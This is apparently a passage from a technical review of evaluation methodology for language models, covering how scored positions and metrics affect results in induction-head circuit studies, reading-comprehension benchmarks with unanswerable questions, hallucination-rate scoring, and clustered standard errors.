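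Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the choice of dataset as part of the definition of a behaviour, so that evidence for a narrow explanation isn't mistaken for evidence for a broad one. On that view, 35% and 28.2% are the standard account's scores on different behaviours, and neither is its "true" score.

### Automated searches that score repeated tokens

Position selection also affects which components researchers find. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits by deleting connections. It works backwards from the model's output, replacing the signal at each connection with the one from a different input. If this moves the model's predictions away from the original ones by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. It measures the distance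 with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

For induction, Conmy and colleagues used 40 sequences of 300 tokens and measured the divergence only at the second B in patterns of the form A, B … A, B. This selects positions by outcome, because it leaves out every position where A recurred with a different continuation. At one threshold, the search found the two induction heads and the previous-token head that other researchers had found by hand.

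Without selecting positions, the same threshold might have deleted the induction connections. Suppose cutting a connection changes the divergence by 1 at a tenth of the positions and has no effect elsewhere. The average change over all positions is 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.56 that Conmy and colleagues used in this example. An experimenter could lower the threshold, but the search would then also keep connections unrelated to induction that have small effects everywhere.

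However, this search can't identify parts of the model that prevent wrong copies. If a connection matters only when A is followed by something new, deleting it has no effect at the scored positions. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) partly addresses this by giving its search 25 sequences that repeat ten random tokens and 25 that don't repeat. But it compares induction circuits across language models using only the mean loss on the repeated tokens.

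The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of positions. A common test case is indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "After Tom and Anna sat down, Anna passed the salt to", where the correct answer is "Tom". Conmy and colleagues compared the connections that ACDC found in the language model GPT-2 Small with a circuit that researchers had worked out by hand. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the search scored 0.869 when the objective was to preserve the model's whole output distribution, but 0.589 when it was to maximize the difference between the two names' scores. The second objective rewards circuits for doing the task better than the model, so the search drops attention heads that lower the right answer's score.

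*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined the hand-built circuit. The original researchers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They had kept each head only at the token positions where they believed it mattered, and replaced everything else with averages. Scores rose above 100% or fell below 0% under other reasonable choices, such as keeping a head at all positions, removing connections instead of whole heads, or replacing signals with those from another sentence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly finds that circuits look more accurate when a test preserves more than the specific connections the search identified.

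### Separate scores for inputs with and without a pattern

The best-known ablations of induction heads in larger models score a single answer per prompt. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) gave models labelled examples followed by a new item to label. In one task, Repetition, a string such as XHXH has the label "Foo" and a random string such as ZEWF has the label "Bar". They ranked heads by prefix matching and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with their averages.

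With ten examples, Llama-3-8B labelled 91.3% of the strings correctly. Removing the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy to 59.7%, and removing the top 3% reduced it to 51.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing a random 3% of heads from the same layers reduced it only to 79.7%, so general damage to the model does not account for the full loss.

Crosbie and Shutova also tried leaving the heads in place and blocking only the attention from each token to tokens that had followed similar ones, which are the links that induction would use. On the Repetition task, blocking these links in 3% of heads reduced accuracy to 58.7%, which is most of the drop caused by removing the heads. On a task with pairs of words, blocking the links lowered accuracy by 17.2 points and removing the heads lowered it by 30.0, so the heads seem to contribute something there beyond the blocked links.

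In a second model, InternLM2-20B, blocking the links usually did more damage than removing the heads, probably because attention weights must sum to one. A blocked head shifts its attention to other positions and outputs information from them, which may disrupt later layers more than an average output does.

Each label applied to half the test items, so the reported accuracy is the average of the model's recall (the share of items it labels correctly) on the two classes. An accuracy near 50% could mean that the model guesses, always answers "Foo" or always answers "Bar". *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) therefore reports the two recalls separately instead of combining them in an F1 score. That study used Llama-3.1-8B and very similar tasks, but switched heads off by setting their attention weights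 to zero.

The table gives the change in recall, in percentage points, with ten examples in the prompt. The averages are calculated from the published recalls.

| Task | 1% removed: Pattern | Non-Pattern | Average | 3% removed: Pattern | Non-Pattern | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (XHXH) | −2.5 | −44.4 | −23 | −76.7 | +14.5 | −31 |
| Recursion (VDDD) | +0.1 | −46.5 | −23 | −77.1 | +18.7 | −29 |
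| Centre-embedding (XBVBX) | +5.2 | −38.1 | −16 | −75.4 | +37.9 | −19 |
| Word pairs (vegetable, vehicle) | −1.2 | −22.9 | −12 | −63.2 | +18.3 | −22 |

On centre-embedding, the two ablations look almost equally harmful on average, but they cause opposite failures. With 1% of heads removed, the model still recognises patterns but mislabels many random strings. With 3% removed, it misses most patterns and labels more random strings correctly. Removing 3% of heads at random never changed recall by more than about six points.

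Doan and colleagues expected these components to matter mainly for Pattern inputs, but the results at 1% don't fit that expectation well. They attribute the gains on Non-Pattern inputs to a weaker bias towards seeing patterns. The effect on these inputs varied by model and was reversed in Qwen2.5-7B.

The choice of labels might also explain the result. In their prompts, "Foo" always marks a pattern and "Bar" its absence. If the damaged model had come to prefer the word "Bar", recall would likewise fall on prompts with a pattern and rise on prompts without one. Repeating the ablation with the labels swapped would separate the two explanations. Some of the damaged models also produced broken output that was neither label, which counts as an error in both classes. Crosbie and Shutova avoided this by comparing only the probabilities of the permitted labels.

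Induction can also act on Non-Pattern inputs. Both kinds of prompt end in a colon, and earlier colons are followed by labels that the model can copy. Crosbie and Shutova observed an induction head attending from the final colon to those labels. The split therefore separates two kinds of answer and doesn't identify positions where the circuit should be inactive.

Doan and colleagues ran the same comparison on "repetition neurons", units in the model's other layers that become more active when generated text starts repeating. Switching off 250 of them in the last fifth of the layers lowered Pattern recall by 38 to 68 points. Switching off 250 in the middle layers lowered it by at most seven points but still made generated text less repetitive. Testing on Pattern inputs alone would have made the middle-layer neurons seem to do very little.

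### Leaving predictable tokens out of the training loss

Ablation shows what a trained model relies on, but not whether it needed induction heads to develop its other abilities. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, studied this by changing the loss mask. Their method, HAPAX, excludes from the loss each token that completes a pair already seen in the same context:

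$$\mathcal M=\{\,j:\ (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\ \text{for some } i<j\,\}$$

These tokens made up 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

Şahin and colleagues trained one billion-parameter model this way and another with the ordinary loss. To test copying, they gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and the model had to supply the 25th. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens masked at random, scored 93.5%, so the drop in copying came from which positions they masked, not how many.

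The mask leaves out the positions where copying would give the right token and keeps those where it would give the wrong one, so training penalizes induction as well as failing to reward it. In the sequence A B C A B A D, it leaves out only the second B. The loss still includes the last A, where copying would give C, and the D, where copying would give B.

The trained heads are consistent with such a penalty. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. A mask that selected by input would remove both the reward and the penalty, but it would leave out about two thirds of the tokens in text like this, based on counts by Aoyama and colleagues.

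Other in-context abilities survived. Şahin and colleagues used 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals. In some tasks the right answer can appear among the examples by chance, so they ran a second version that kept it out of the examples.

| Accuracy at the end of training | Ordinary loss | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
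| All 34 tasks, standard examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 tasks, answer excluded from examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, standard examples | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, answer excluded | 4.7% | 18.1% |

The ranking of the models depends on which prompts are scored. The ordinary model evidently gained much of its accuracy on the sentence-level tasks by copying labels. But scoring only prompts whose examples don't contain the answer also favours HAPAX, which learned in training that a token won't be followed by the same token as before. Its accuracy on those tasks doubled when the answer was absent from the examples, as we would expect if it had learned to avoid repetition. The results are good evidence that these abilities can develop with much less copying, but weaker evidence that masking improves them.

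Average loss would have made HAPAX look much worse. At step 5,000, the validation loss was 2.67 for the ordinary model and 3.76 for HAPAX. If the whole gap came from the 31.7% of positions that are masked, HAPAX's loss at those positions would be about 3.4 nats higher than the ordinary model's.

Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score, which compares losses at the 50th and 500th tokens, is similarly misleading here. Over all texts, the score improved suddenly in the ordinary model and worsened in HAPAX. When Şahin and colleagues used only texts where copying could predict neither token, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models' scores no longer differed significantly.

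### When a circuit should stay idle

Scoring only selected positions is the right choice for testing whether a circuit causes copying, because the hypothesis predicts damage only where there is something to copy. Including other positions dilutes the evidence for reasons unrelated to the claim. The Redwood researchers describe scoring only the listed tokens as equivalent to testing, on all tokens, a weaker hypothesis that doesn't cover the unlisted ones. That is legitimate as long as nobody later treats the result as support for the stronger hypothesis.

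A fuller account also has to explain why the circuit doesn't interfere at positions where it shouldn't act. If an induction head is idle where the current token is new, replacing its output there should leave the model's predictions unchanged. If the head sometimes copies wrongly, removing it should improve them. Scoring only positions where copying always works can't test either possibility.

The result of a copying test also depends on how copies are scored. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that models without their token-level induction heads often paraphrase text they would otherwise copy word for word. A test that accepts only the exact next token counts this as failure, although the model has retrieved the meaning through other heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) extends the test to other tasks, comparing the damage from removing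 a task's own circuit with that from removing circuits found for different tasks. If the damage is equal, the circuit is not specific to its task, however large the damage is.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on successful cases. For the task of choosing between two names, it measures how often a circuit makes the same choice as the full model, separately for the model's correct and wrong answers. With everything outside the circuit replaced by averages, the hand-built circuit agreed with GPT-2 Small on 99.5% of the correct answers but only 15.2% of the errors. Automatically discovered circuits reproduced 11.4% to 41.7% of the errors.

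An overall average would hide this almost completely. GPT-2 Small made only 225 errors on 26,000 prompts in a later test set, so the hand-built circuit would agree with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts.

Errors tend to occur when the two names have similar scores, so a slight disturbance can change the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared correct and wrong answers with equally close scores, and the gap remained on this task. They then restored some of the heads the hand-built circuit leaves out, each at particular token positions. With 63 such additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors in the later test set, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. In the errors they traced, the restored heads changed the queries and keys of heads already in the circuit, which changed the name those heads retrieved.

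## Question-answering benchmarks: multi-hop questions that may have no answer

Reading tests for language models raise the same scoring problem, except that each question is scored instead of each position. The model receives a text and a question, and some tests include questions that the text doesn't answer. "Unanswerable" then serves as ⊥, and the same error decomposition applies.

The comparison covers only behaviour. A model can answer a question in English from memory, by picking a phrase of the right type, or by following the intended steps. Its score doesn't show which it did, let alone which attention heads it used.

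### SQuAD 2.0 and the score for always abstaining

In the first version of SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford University, every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a model could choose the phrase that best fitted the question without checking that the text supported it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraphs don't answer. Crowdworkers wrote each of these so that its paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and the question asks for the treaty's name. The tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which the paragraph also mentions.

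Of the 8,862 test questions, 4,332 are unanswerable, a null fraction of 48.9%. The main score is F1, which measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 100 and any other answer scores 0, so a program that always abstains scores 48.9 overall. The best model scored 66.3 and people scored 89.5. If constant abstention is treated as the chance level and rescaled to 0%, with a perfect score at 100%, the model scores 34% and people score 79%.

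Rajpurkar and colleagues report no separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, and the overall score limits them only loosely. The best model's F1 on the answerable questions could have been as low as 34, if it recognised every unanswerable one. If it instead answered every answerable question perfectly, it abstained correctly on only 31% of the others. The same type of model scored 85.8 on the first version of SQuAD. If it did as well on the answerable questions here, it abstained correctly on about 46% of the unanswerable ones.

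The share of unanswerable questions also affects when a model should abstain. A third of the training questions are unanswerable, compared with about half of the test questions. The models estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when it exceeded a threshold. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a separate development set, where about half of the questions were also unanswerable. This worked slightly better than taking each model's most probable output, possibly because the training and test shares differ.

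Two tests with the same null fraction can differ in difficulty. Rajpurkar and colleagues also trained and tested the models on program-generated unanswerable questions, again mixed roughly evenly with answerable ones. The best F1 was 89.6 when the program swapped names, numbers and other words in existing questions, 83.0 when it paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and 67.6 with the crowdworkers' unanswerable questions. About half of the models' false answers to the crowdworkers' questions exactly matched the tempting phrase that the crowdworker had marked.

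### MuSiQue: one missing link

A multi-hop question requires several facts in sequence. To answer "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", a reader has to find that he died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built the 24,814 questions in *MuSiQue*, which have two to four hops, by joining single-hop questions. The answer to one question had to be a name that appeared in the next. They hid that name and discarded the pair if a model could still answer the second question. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this filter.

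Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, most of them distractors. For the full version of the dataset, Trivedi and colleagues paired every question with an unanswerable one that has the same wording. To do this, they picked one of the question's hops at random and made sure that none of the 20 paragraphs contained the answer to that hop. As in the k-hop task, one failed lookup leaves the whole chain without an answer.

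For each twin, the model must say whether the paragraphs are sufficient. If it is right about both twins, the pair's score is the F1 of its answer to the answerable one; otherwise the pair scores zero. A model that always abstains therefore scores zero, as does one that always answers, even if it gets every answerable question right. A plain average over the two twins would give both models 50%.

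| Model | Answerable questions only (F1) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all paragraphs at once | 40.7 | 24.0 |
| Selects paragraphs, then answers | 52.3 | 34.8 |
| Splits the question into steps, reads all paragraphs at each | 46.4 | 32.2 |
| Splits the question into steps, selects paragraphs at each | 49.0 | 32.2 |
| Sees only one paragraph | 35.7 | 2.3 |
| Sees only the question | 4.6 | 0.0 |

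The one-paragraph model's scores are the best evidence for pairing answerable questions with unanswerable ones. The model doesn't get all the facts that a multi-hop question needs, yet on answerable questions it reaches about two thirds of the best model's score. On pairs it scores almost zero, because a single paragraph rarely shows whether a fact needed for another hop is missing.

The other four models lost 14 to 18 points, but the fall doesn't measure how much worse they became at answering. For the full version, Trivedi and colleagues also trained the models to judge sufficiency, and the pair score is stricter by design. A model that succeeds on 70% of answerable questions and 70% of unanswerable ones would pass only 49% of pairs if its mistakes were independent. Under the same assumption, the fall from 52.3 to 34.8 could mean that the model answered as well as before but failed to abstain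 on a third of the unanswerable twins, or that it became too cautious and missed answers. The pair score doesn't distinguish these failures, so it can't replace separate error rates.

A perfect pair score may also be impossible. One of the researchers judged 50 random examples by hand and agreed with the official label on 45. If disagreements are independent across the two examples in a pair, the researcher would agree with both labels in only about 81% of pairs.

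*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trains models only on answerable MuSiQue questions and tests them only on the 2,417 answerable questions in the development set. This works for studying how well models combine steps, but a model loses no points for never abstaining.

The average score also depends on the mix of hop counts. *ConRAG* (2026) reports that the same set has 1,252 questions with two hops, 760 with three and 405 with four. The best of Trivedi and colleagues' step-by-step models had F1 scores of 57.9, 47.9 and 28.1 on these three groups. Its average is 49.8 when weighted by the number of questions, but would be 44.6 with equal numbers at each length. The model that processes all paragraphs at once stayed near 42 at every length. Its score should have dropped with more hops if it had been following a chain in which each step could fail, so it may have relied on shortcuts.

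### Guessing among the names in the text

The best constant answer, used as the chance level for k-hop tests, is a poor baseline here. If every question has a different answer, any fixed name is almost always wrong, so nearly any model will beat it. A model that only guesses among plausible names can score well above zero.

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave language models with seven or eight billion parameters prompts stating that A is the father of B and B is the father of C, and asked for A's grandchild. The models always chose C. When the prompt also stated that D is the father of E and E is the father of F, they chose C half the time and F the other half. Their perfect score on the first prompt showed only that they could find the end of a chain, because that prompt contained just one chain.

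To see how this guessing arises, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on prompts with five separate chains of three symbols each, drawn from a vocabulary of 30. After about 400 training steps, it spread its guesses roughly evenly over the five chain ends. Whether the resulting accuracy of about 20% looks good depends on the baseline:

| Random choice among | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
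| All 30 symbols | 3.3% |
| The 15 symbols in the chains | 6.7% |
| The five chain ends | 20% |

The model had learned to distinguish end symbols from middle symbols. A middle symbol appears twice, once as a child and once as a parent, whereas an end appears only as a child. The second layer collected the earlier parents at each child's position, and the third layer counted them negatively, so a middle symbol's two appearances cancelled out. This method did not depend on which chain the question was about. After about 800 steps, accuracy rose abruptly towards 100% as the model learned to look up the middle symbol first and then use it to find the end.

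Every prompt in this experiment has an answer. An unanswerable version in the style of MuSiQue would keep the distracting chain but remove the statement that B is the father of C. The correct response would then be that the question can't be answered from the text, and a model that guesses among the ends of the chains would answer F.

Choosing a baseline is harder when the facts come from training instead of the prompt. Suppose a developer trains a model on documents that each describe four married couples and say where one member of each couple was born. The model must later name the city where a particular person's spouse was born, without the document in its prompt. It may have learned only that certain people and cities occur together. If so, it could pick at random among the document's four cities and be right 25% of the time, so accuracy above zero is weak evidence of two-hop reasoning.

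But 25% may be too high a baseline, because it assumes that the model always recalls the right document. If the model does so only 40% of the time, picking at random from that document's four cities would be right 10% of the time. Comparing the correct answer with the document's other cities avoids this problem. Suppose the model names the correct city on 16% of questions and each of the other three on 8%. Its accuracy is below 25%, but it names the correct city twice as often as each of the others, which association with the document alone wouldn't explain.

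### A denominator that changes with the model

General-knowledge questions have answers, but a model may not know them. Abstaining is then better than guessing wrongly, but a test that counts only correct answers scores them the same. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that such scoring makes models that guess look better than careful ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained 52% of the time, while the older o4-mini abstained 1% of the time.

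Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, counts wrong answers separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models had no documents or search tools, and the instructions told them to answer only if confident. With $c$ correct answers, $p$ partially correct ones, $i$ incorrect ones and $a$ abstentions,

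$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The denominator is neither all questions nor all the answers the model gave. Partially correct answers, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8, count in the denominator but not as hallucinations.

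The table shows four invented models, each with 100 questions and no partially correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | 38 | 5% | 3% |
| B | 60 | 36 | 4 | 90% | 38% |
| C | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 11% |
| D | 20 | 10 | 70 | 12.5% | 33% |

A and B have the same accuracy but very different hallucination rates, because A usually abstains when it doesn't know and B almost always guesses. C and D give the same number of wrong answers, but C's hallucination rate is four times as high because the rate divides wrong answers by failures, and C has fewer failures. A user who sees only the answers given would find C much more reliable than D.

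In the results of Jackson and colleagues, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort both answered 39% of questions correctly, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. These rates imply that Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%.

Recent rates vary even more. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers the current version of the test, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Astra nevertheless had the second-highest accuracy. If that accuracy were 65%, for example, a rate of 59% would mean that Astra answered about 21% of all questions incorrectly.

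The ranking of current models depends on how a test treats wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on accuracy but behind it on the benchmark's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1 with an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 59%, with wrong answers to about 5% of questions.

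The hallucination rate resembles the null-position error, but it counts only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Each model is therefore scored on a different set of questions, which is the same problem as letting each model select its own tokens in natural text. Fable 5.1's set is 32% of the questions and Carbon's is about 41%, so part of the gap between their rates could come from the difference in questions.

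Changes to the test also limit comparisons over time. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose by only four points, so accuracy alone would have hidden most of that improvement. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, revised others and added new ones. Removing a question that a model answers correctly lowers its accuracy but not its hallucination rate, which is calculated only over questions the model doesn't answer correctly. But the new and revised questions can change the rate, so we can't conclude from the rise from 51% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI's models now guess more.

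A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either. Before the October update, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives this benchmark a weight of 15% in the firm's overall ranking of models, with 10 points for accuracy and five for avoiding hallucination. A model that always abstained would earn all five hallucination points, a third of the benchmark's total.

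## Reporting which positions were scored

Reporting a few more numbers would remove ambiguities such as the wide ranges of possible applicable-position error for the models of Liu and colleagues.

### What a reader needs

The list below is an inference from such ambiguities and from the error equation, not a published standard.

- The rule that selects the scored positions, and whether it uses the input or the outcome. In a k-hop test, the input alone determines which positions are applicable. In natural text, selecting by outcome removes every position where copying would fail. The rule should also cover start tokens and task labels, which can add easy positions.
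- The null fraction for each number of hops, string length and alphabet size. Without it, nobody can convert an all-position error into an applicable-position error. An average over all hop counts isn't enough, because the fraction rises steeply with the number of hops.
- The applicable-position error $e_A$ and the null-position error $e_0$, side by side, because either can be zero while the other is 100%.
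- The numbers of missed answers, wrong symbols and false answers. A reader can compute most other scores from these counts. Researchers should also say whether they blocked ⊥ at applicable positions, since this can lower the measured error.
- The chance level for the scored positions, along with the accuracy of any known shortcut, such as copying a nearby letter. A score is evidence of lookups only if it beats both.
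- The training loss mask. A high null-position error says little about what a model can learn if its training loss never covered null positions.
- The number of strings, and whether each string or each position has equal weight.

Publishing the outputs lets readers check all of these scores. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) recommends this so that others can re-score the outputs under different criteria. For a k-hop test, a table would be enough, with one row per position that gives the string number, the position, the correct output and the model's output. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language model evaluations, also works from a table of items instead of summary scores.

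### A complete report for one invented model

Suppose a researcher tests a model at 16 hops on 100 random strings. Each string has 99 letters from an alphabet of four, with no letter twice in a row. The training loss covered every letter position, and the model can output ⊥ at any position. The test scores all 99 letter positions but not the token that gives the number of hops.

| Positions | Correct | Wrong letter | Missed answer | False answer | Total |
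|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable | 4,000 | 600 | 400 | – | 5,000 |
| Null | 4,410 | – | – | 490 | 4,900 |
| All | 8,410 | 600 | 400 | 490 | 9,900 |

The mistakes are spread unevenly over the strings. For simplicity, suppose the strings fall into three groups, with identical counts within each group. Every string has 50 applicable and 49 null positions.

| Number of strings | Wrong letters in each | Missed answers in each | False answers in each |
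|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 30 | 12 | 8 | 11 |

The two tables give every summary score:

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Null fraction π | 4,900 / 9,900 | 49.5% |
| Applicable-position error $e_A$ | (600 + 400) / 5,000 | 20.0% |
| – from wrong letters | 600 / 5,000 | 12.0% |
| – from missed answers | 400 / 5,000 | 8.0% |
| Null-position error $e_0$ | 490 / 4,900 | 10.0% |
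| All-position error $E$ | 1,490 / 9,900 | 15.1% |
| Chance level, all positions | always ⊥ | 49.5% |
| Chance level, applicable positions | always the same letter | 25.0% |
| Normalized accuracy, all positions | (0.8495 − 0.4949) / (1 − 0.4949) | 70.2% |
| Normalized accuracy, applicable positions | (0.80 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) | 73.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | (80% + 90%) / 2 | 85.0% |
| Precision | 4,000 / (4,000 + 600 + 490) | 78.6% |
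| Recall | 4,000 / 5,000 | 80.0% |
| F1 | 2 × 4,000 / (5,090 + 5,000) | 79.3% |
| Whole-string accuracy | 30 / 100 | 30.0% |

Balanced accuracy here is the average of the accuracy at applicable positions and the accuracy at null positions. Precision is the share of the model's letters that are correct, and recall is the share of applicable positions where the model outputs the correct letter. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Whole-string accuracy is the share of strings with no mistakes.

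### Pooled and per-string averages

In the worked example, every string has 50 applicable positions, so pooling positions across strings and averaging the per-string error rates both give an applicable-position error of 20%.

That equality is typical of random strings of this kind. Two lookups from different positions never land on the same place, because if both start from the same letter, the later one matches the earlier one's starting point or a more recent copy. No lookup lands on position 1, because a lookup always lands just after a match. The first lookup fails at the four positions where the letters first appear. A chain that fails on its second hop must have landed on one of the three first appearances after position 1, so at most three positions fail on that hop. The same argument gives at most three more for each further hop, so a string has at most $4+3\times15=49$ null positions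 at 16 hops. Since the average is within 0.01 of that maximum, at least 99% of strings have exactly 49.

The 61% error that Sanford and colleagues report for their four-layer model at 16 hops is therefore almost the same as a pooled error. The only difference comes from the extra first position in their formula.

The two averages separate when the number of scored positions varies. Suppose the researcher adds 100 one-hop strings, each with 95 applicable positions, and the model has an error of 2% on them. It makes 190 mistakes at 9,500 positions, in addition to the 1,000 mistakes at 5,000 positions in the 16-hop strings. The pooled error is

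$$\frac{190+1{,}000}{9{,}500+5{,}000}\approx 8.2\%$$

while the per-string average is 11%. Pooling gives the easy one-hop strings almost twice the weight of the hard ones. In natural text, the number of repeated tokens also varies from one passage to the next, so the same choice arises there.

Some short strings have no applicable positions. For example, abcdabcd has no three-hop answer at any position, so its applicable-position error is 0/0. A researcher who averages over strings has to leave such strings out and should report how many there are.

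### Standard errors by string

The 5,000 applicable positions are not independent tests, because chains in the same string share lookups. In baebcabebdea, the only two positions with a three-hop answer are 9 and 11, and both chains use the lookup from position 8. A model that gets this lookup wrong will probably get both answers wrong. The string is therefore the natural unit for measuring uncertainty.

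Reading tests have the same structure when they ask several questions about one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for them. With each string as a cluster, the formula in compact form is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Bigl(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Bigr)^2}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is 1 if the output at scored position $i$ of string $c$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, $\bar s$ is the pooled error, and $n$ is the number of scored positions. The inner sum is the number of mistakes in a string minus the number expected at the average rate.

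In the worked example, the average string has 10 mistakes at applicable positions. Thirty strings have none, 40 have 10 and 30 have 20. The middle group contributes nothing to the sum, and each of the other 60 strings contributes $10^2=100$. The standard error of $e_A$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt{60\times100}}{5{,}000}\approx 1.55\text{ percentage points}$$

The usual formula for independent positions, $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/5{,}000}$, gives only 0.57 points. The 5,000 positions are about as informative as 667 independent ones.

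| Error | Estimate | Standard error if positions were independent | Standard error by string |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_A$ | 20.0% | 0.57 points | 1.55 points |
| $e_0$ | 10.0% | 0.43 points | 0.88 points |
| $E$ | 15.1% | 0.36 points | 1.22 points |

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For $e_A$ it runs from 17.0% to 23.0%, whereas the independence formula would give 18.9% to 21.1%. A paper could report the result in one sentence: "At 16 hops, the error was 20.0% (standard error 1.5) at applicable positions and 10.0% (0.9) at null positions, on 100 strings with a null fraction of 49.5%."

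The size of the correction depends on how strongly mistakes cluster. In Miller's tests of Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller advises reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. Many papers give no measure of uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

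To compare two models on the same strings, a researcher can apply the formula to the difference between their scores at each position. Suppose a second model makes two fewer mistakes at applicable positions in each of the 70 strings where the first model makes any. Its error is 17.2%, which is 2.8 points lower than the first model's. Treating the two results as unrelated gives this difference a standard error of about 2.1 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The paired calculation gives a standard error of 0.18 points, because the second model does better in 70 strings and worse in none.

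These standard errors describe how the result might change on new strings. *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. That population is hypothetical for most benchmarks, but a k-hop researcher can generate new strings from it at will.

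Retraining the same architecture from a different random start could change the error much more than drawing new test strings does, and testing one model on more strings would not show this. To support a claim about an architecture rather than one trained model, the researcher also needs several training runs and should report the spread of their errors.

### What each summary leaves out

The two models that each do half the task make the differences between summary scores easy to see.

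| Summary at 16 hops | Worked example | Always outputs ⊥ | Perfect lookups, never outputs ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-position error | 15.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Applicable-position error | 20.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85.0% | 50% | 50% |
| F1 | 79.3% | 0% | 67.1% |
| Whole-string accuracy | 30.0% | 0% | 0% |

Unlike the all-position error, balanced accuracy gives applicable and null positions equal weight, so changing the null fraction alone doesn't affect it. But it doesn't show whether the errors were at applicable or null positions. It can also be noisy when there are few null positions. At one hop, 100 strings contain only 400 null positions, but together they count as much as the 9,500 applicable ones.

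F1 includes false answers, unlike the applicable-position error. But it ignores correct nulls and counts a wrong letter twice, once as an incorrect output and once as a missed correct one. It also depends on the null fraction, so the model that never outputs ⊥ has an F1 of 67.1% at 16 hops and 97.9% at one hop, although its lookups are perfect in both cases.

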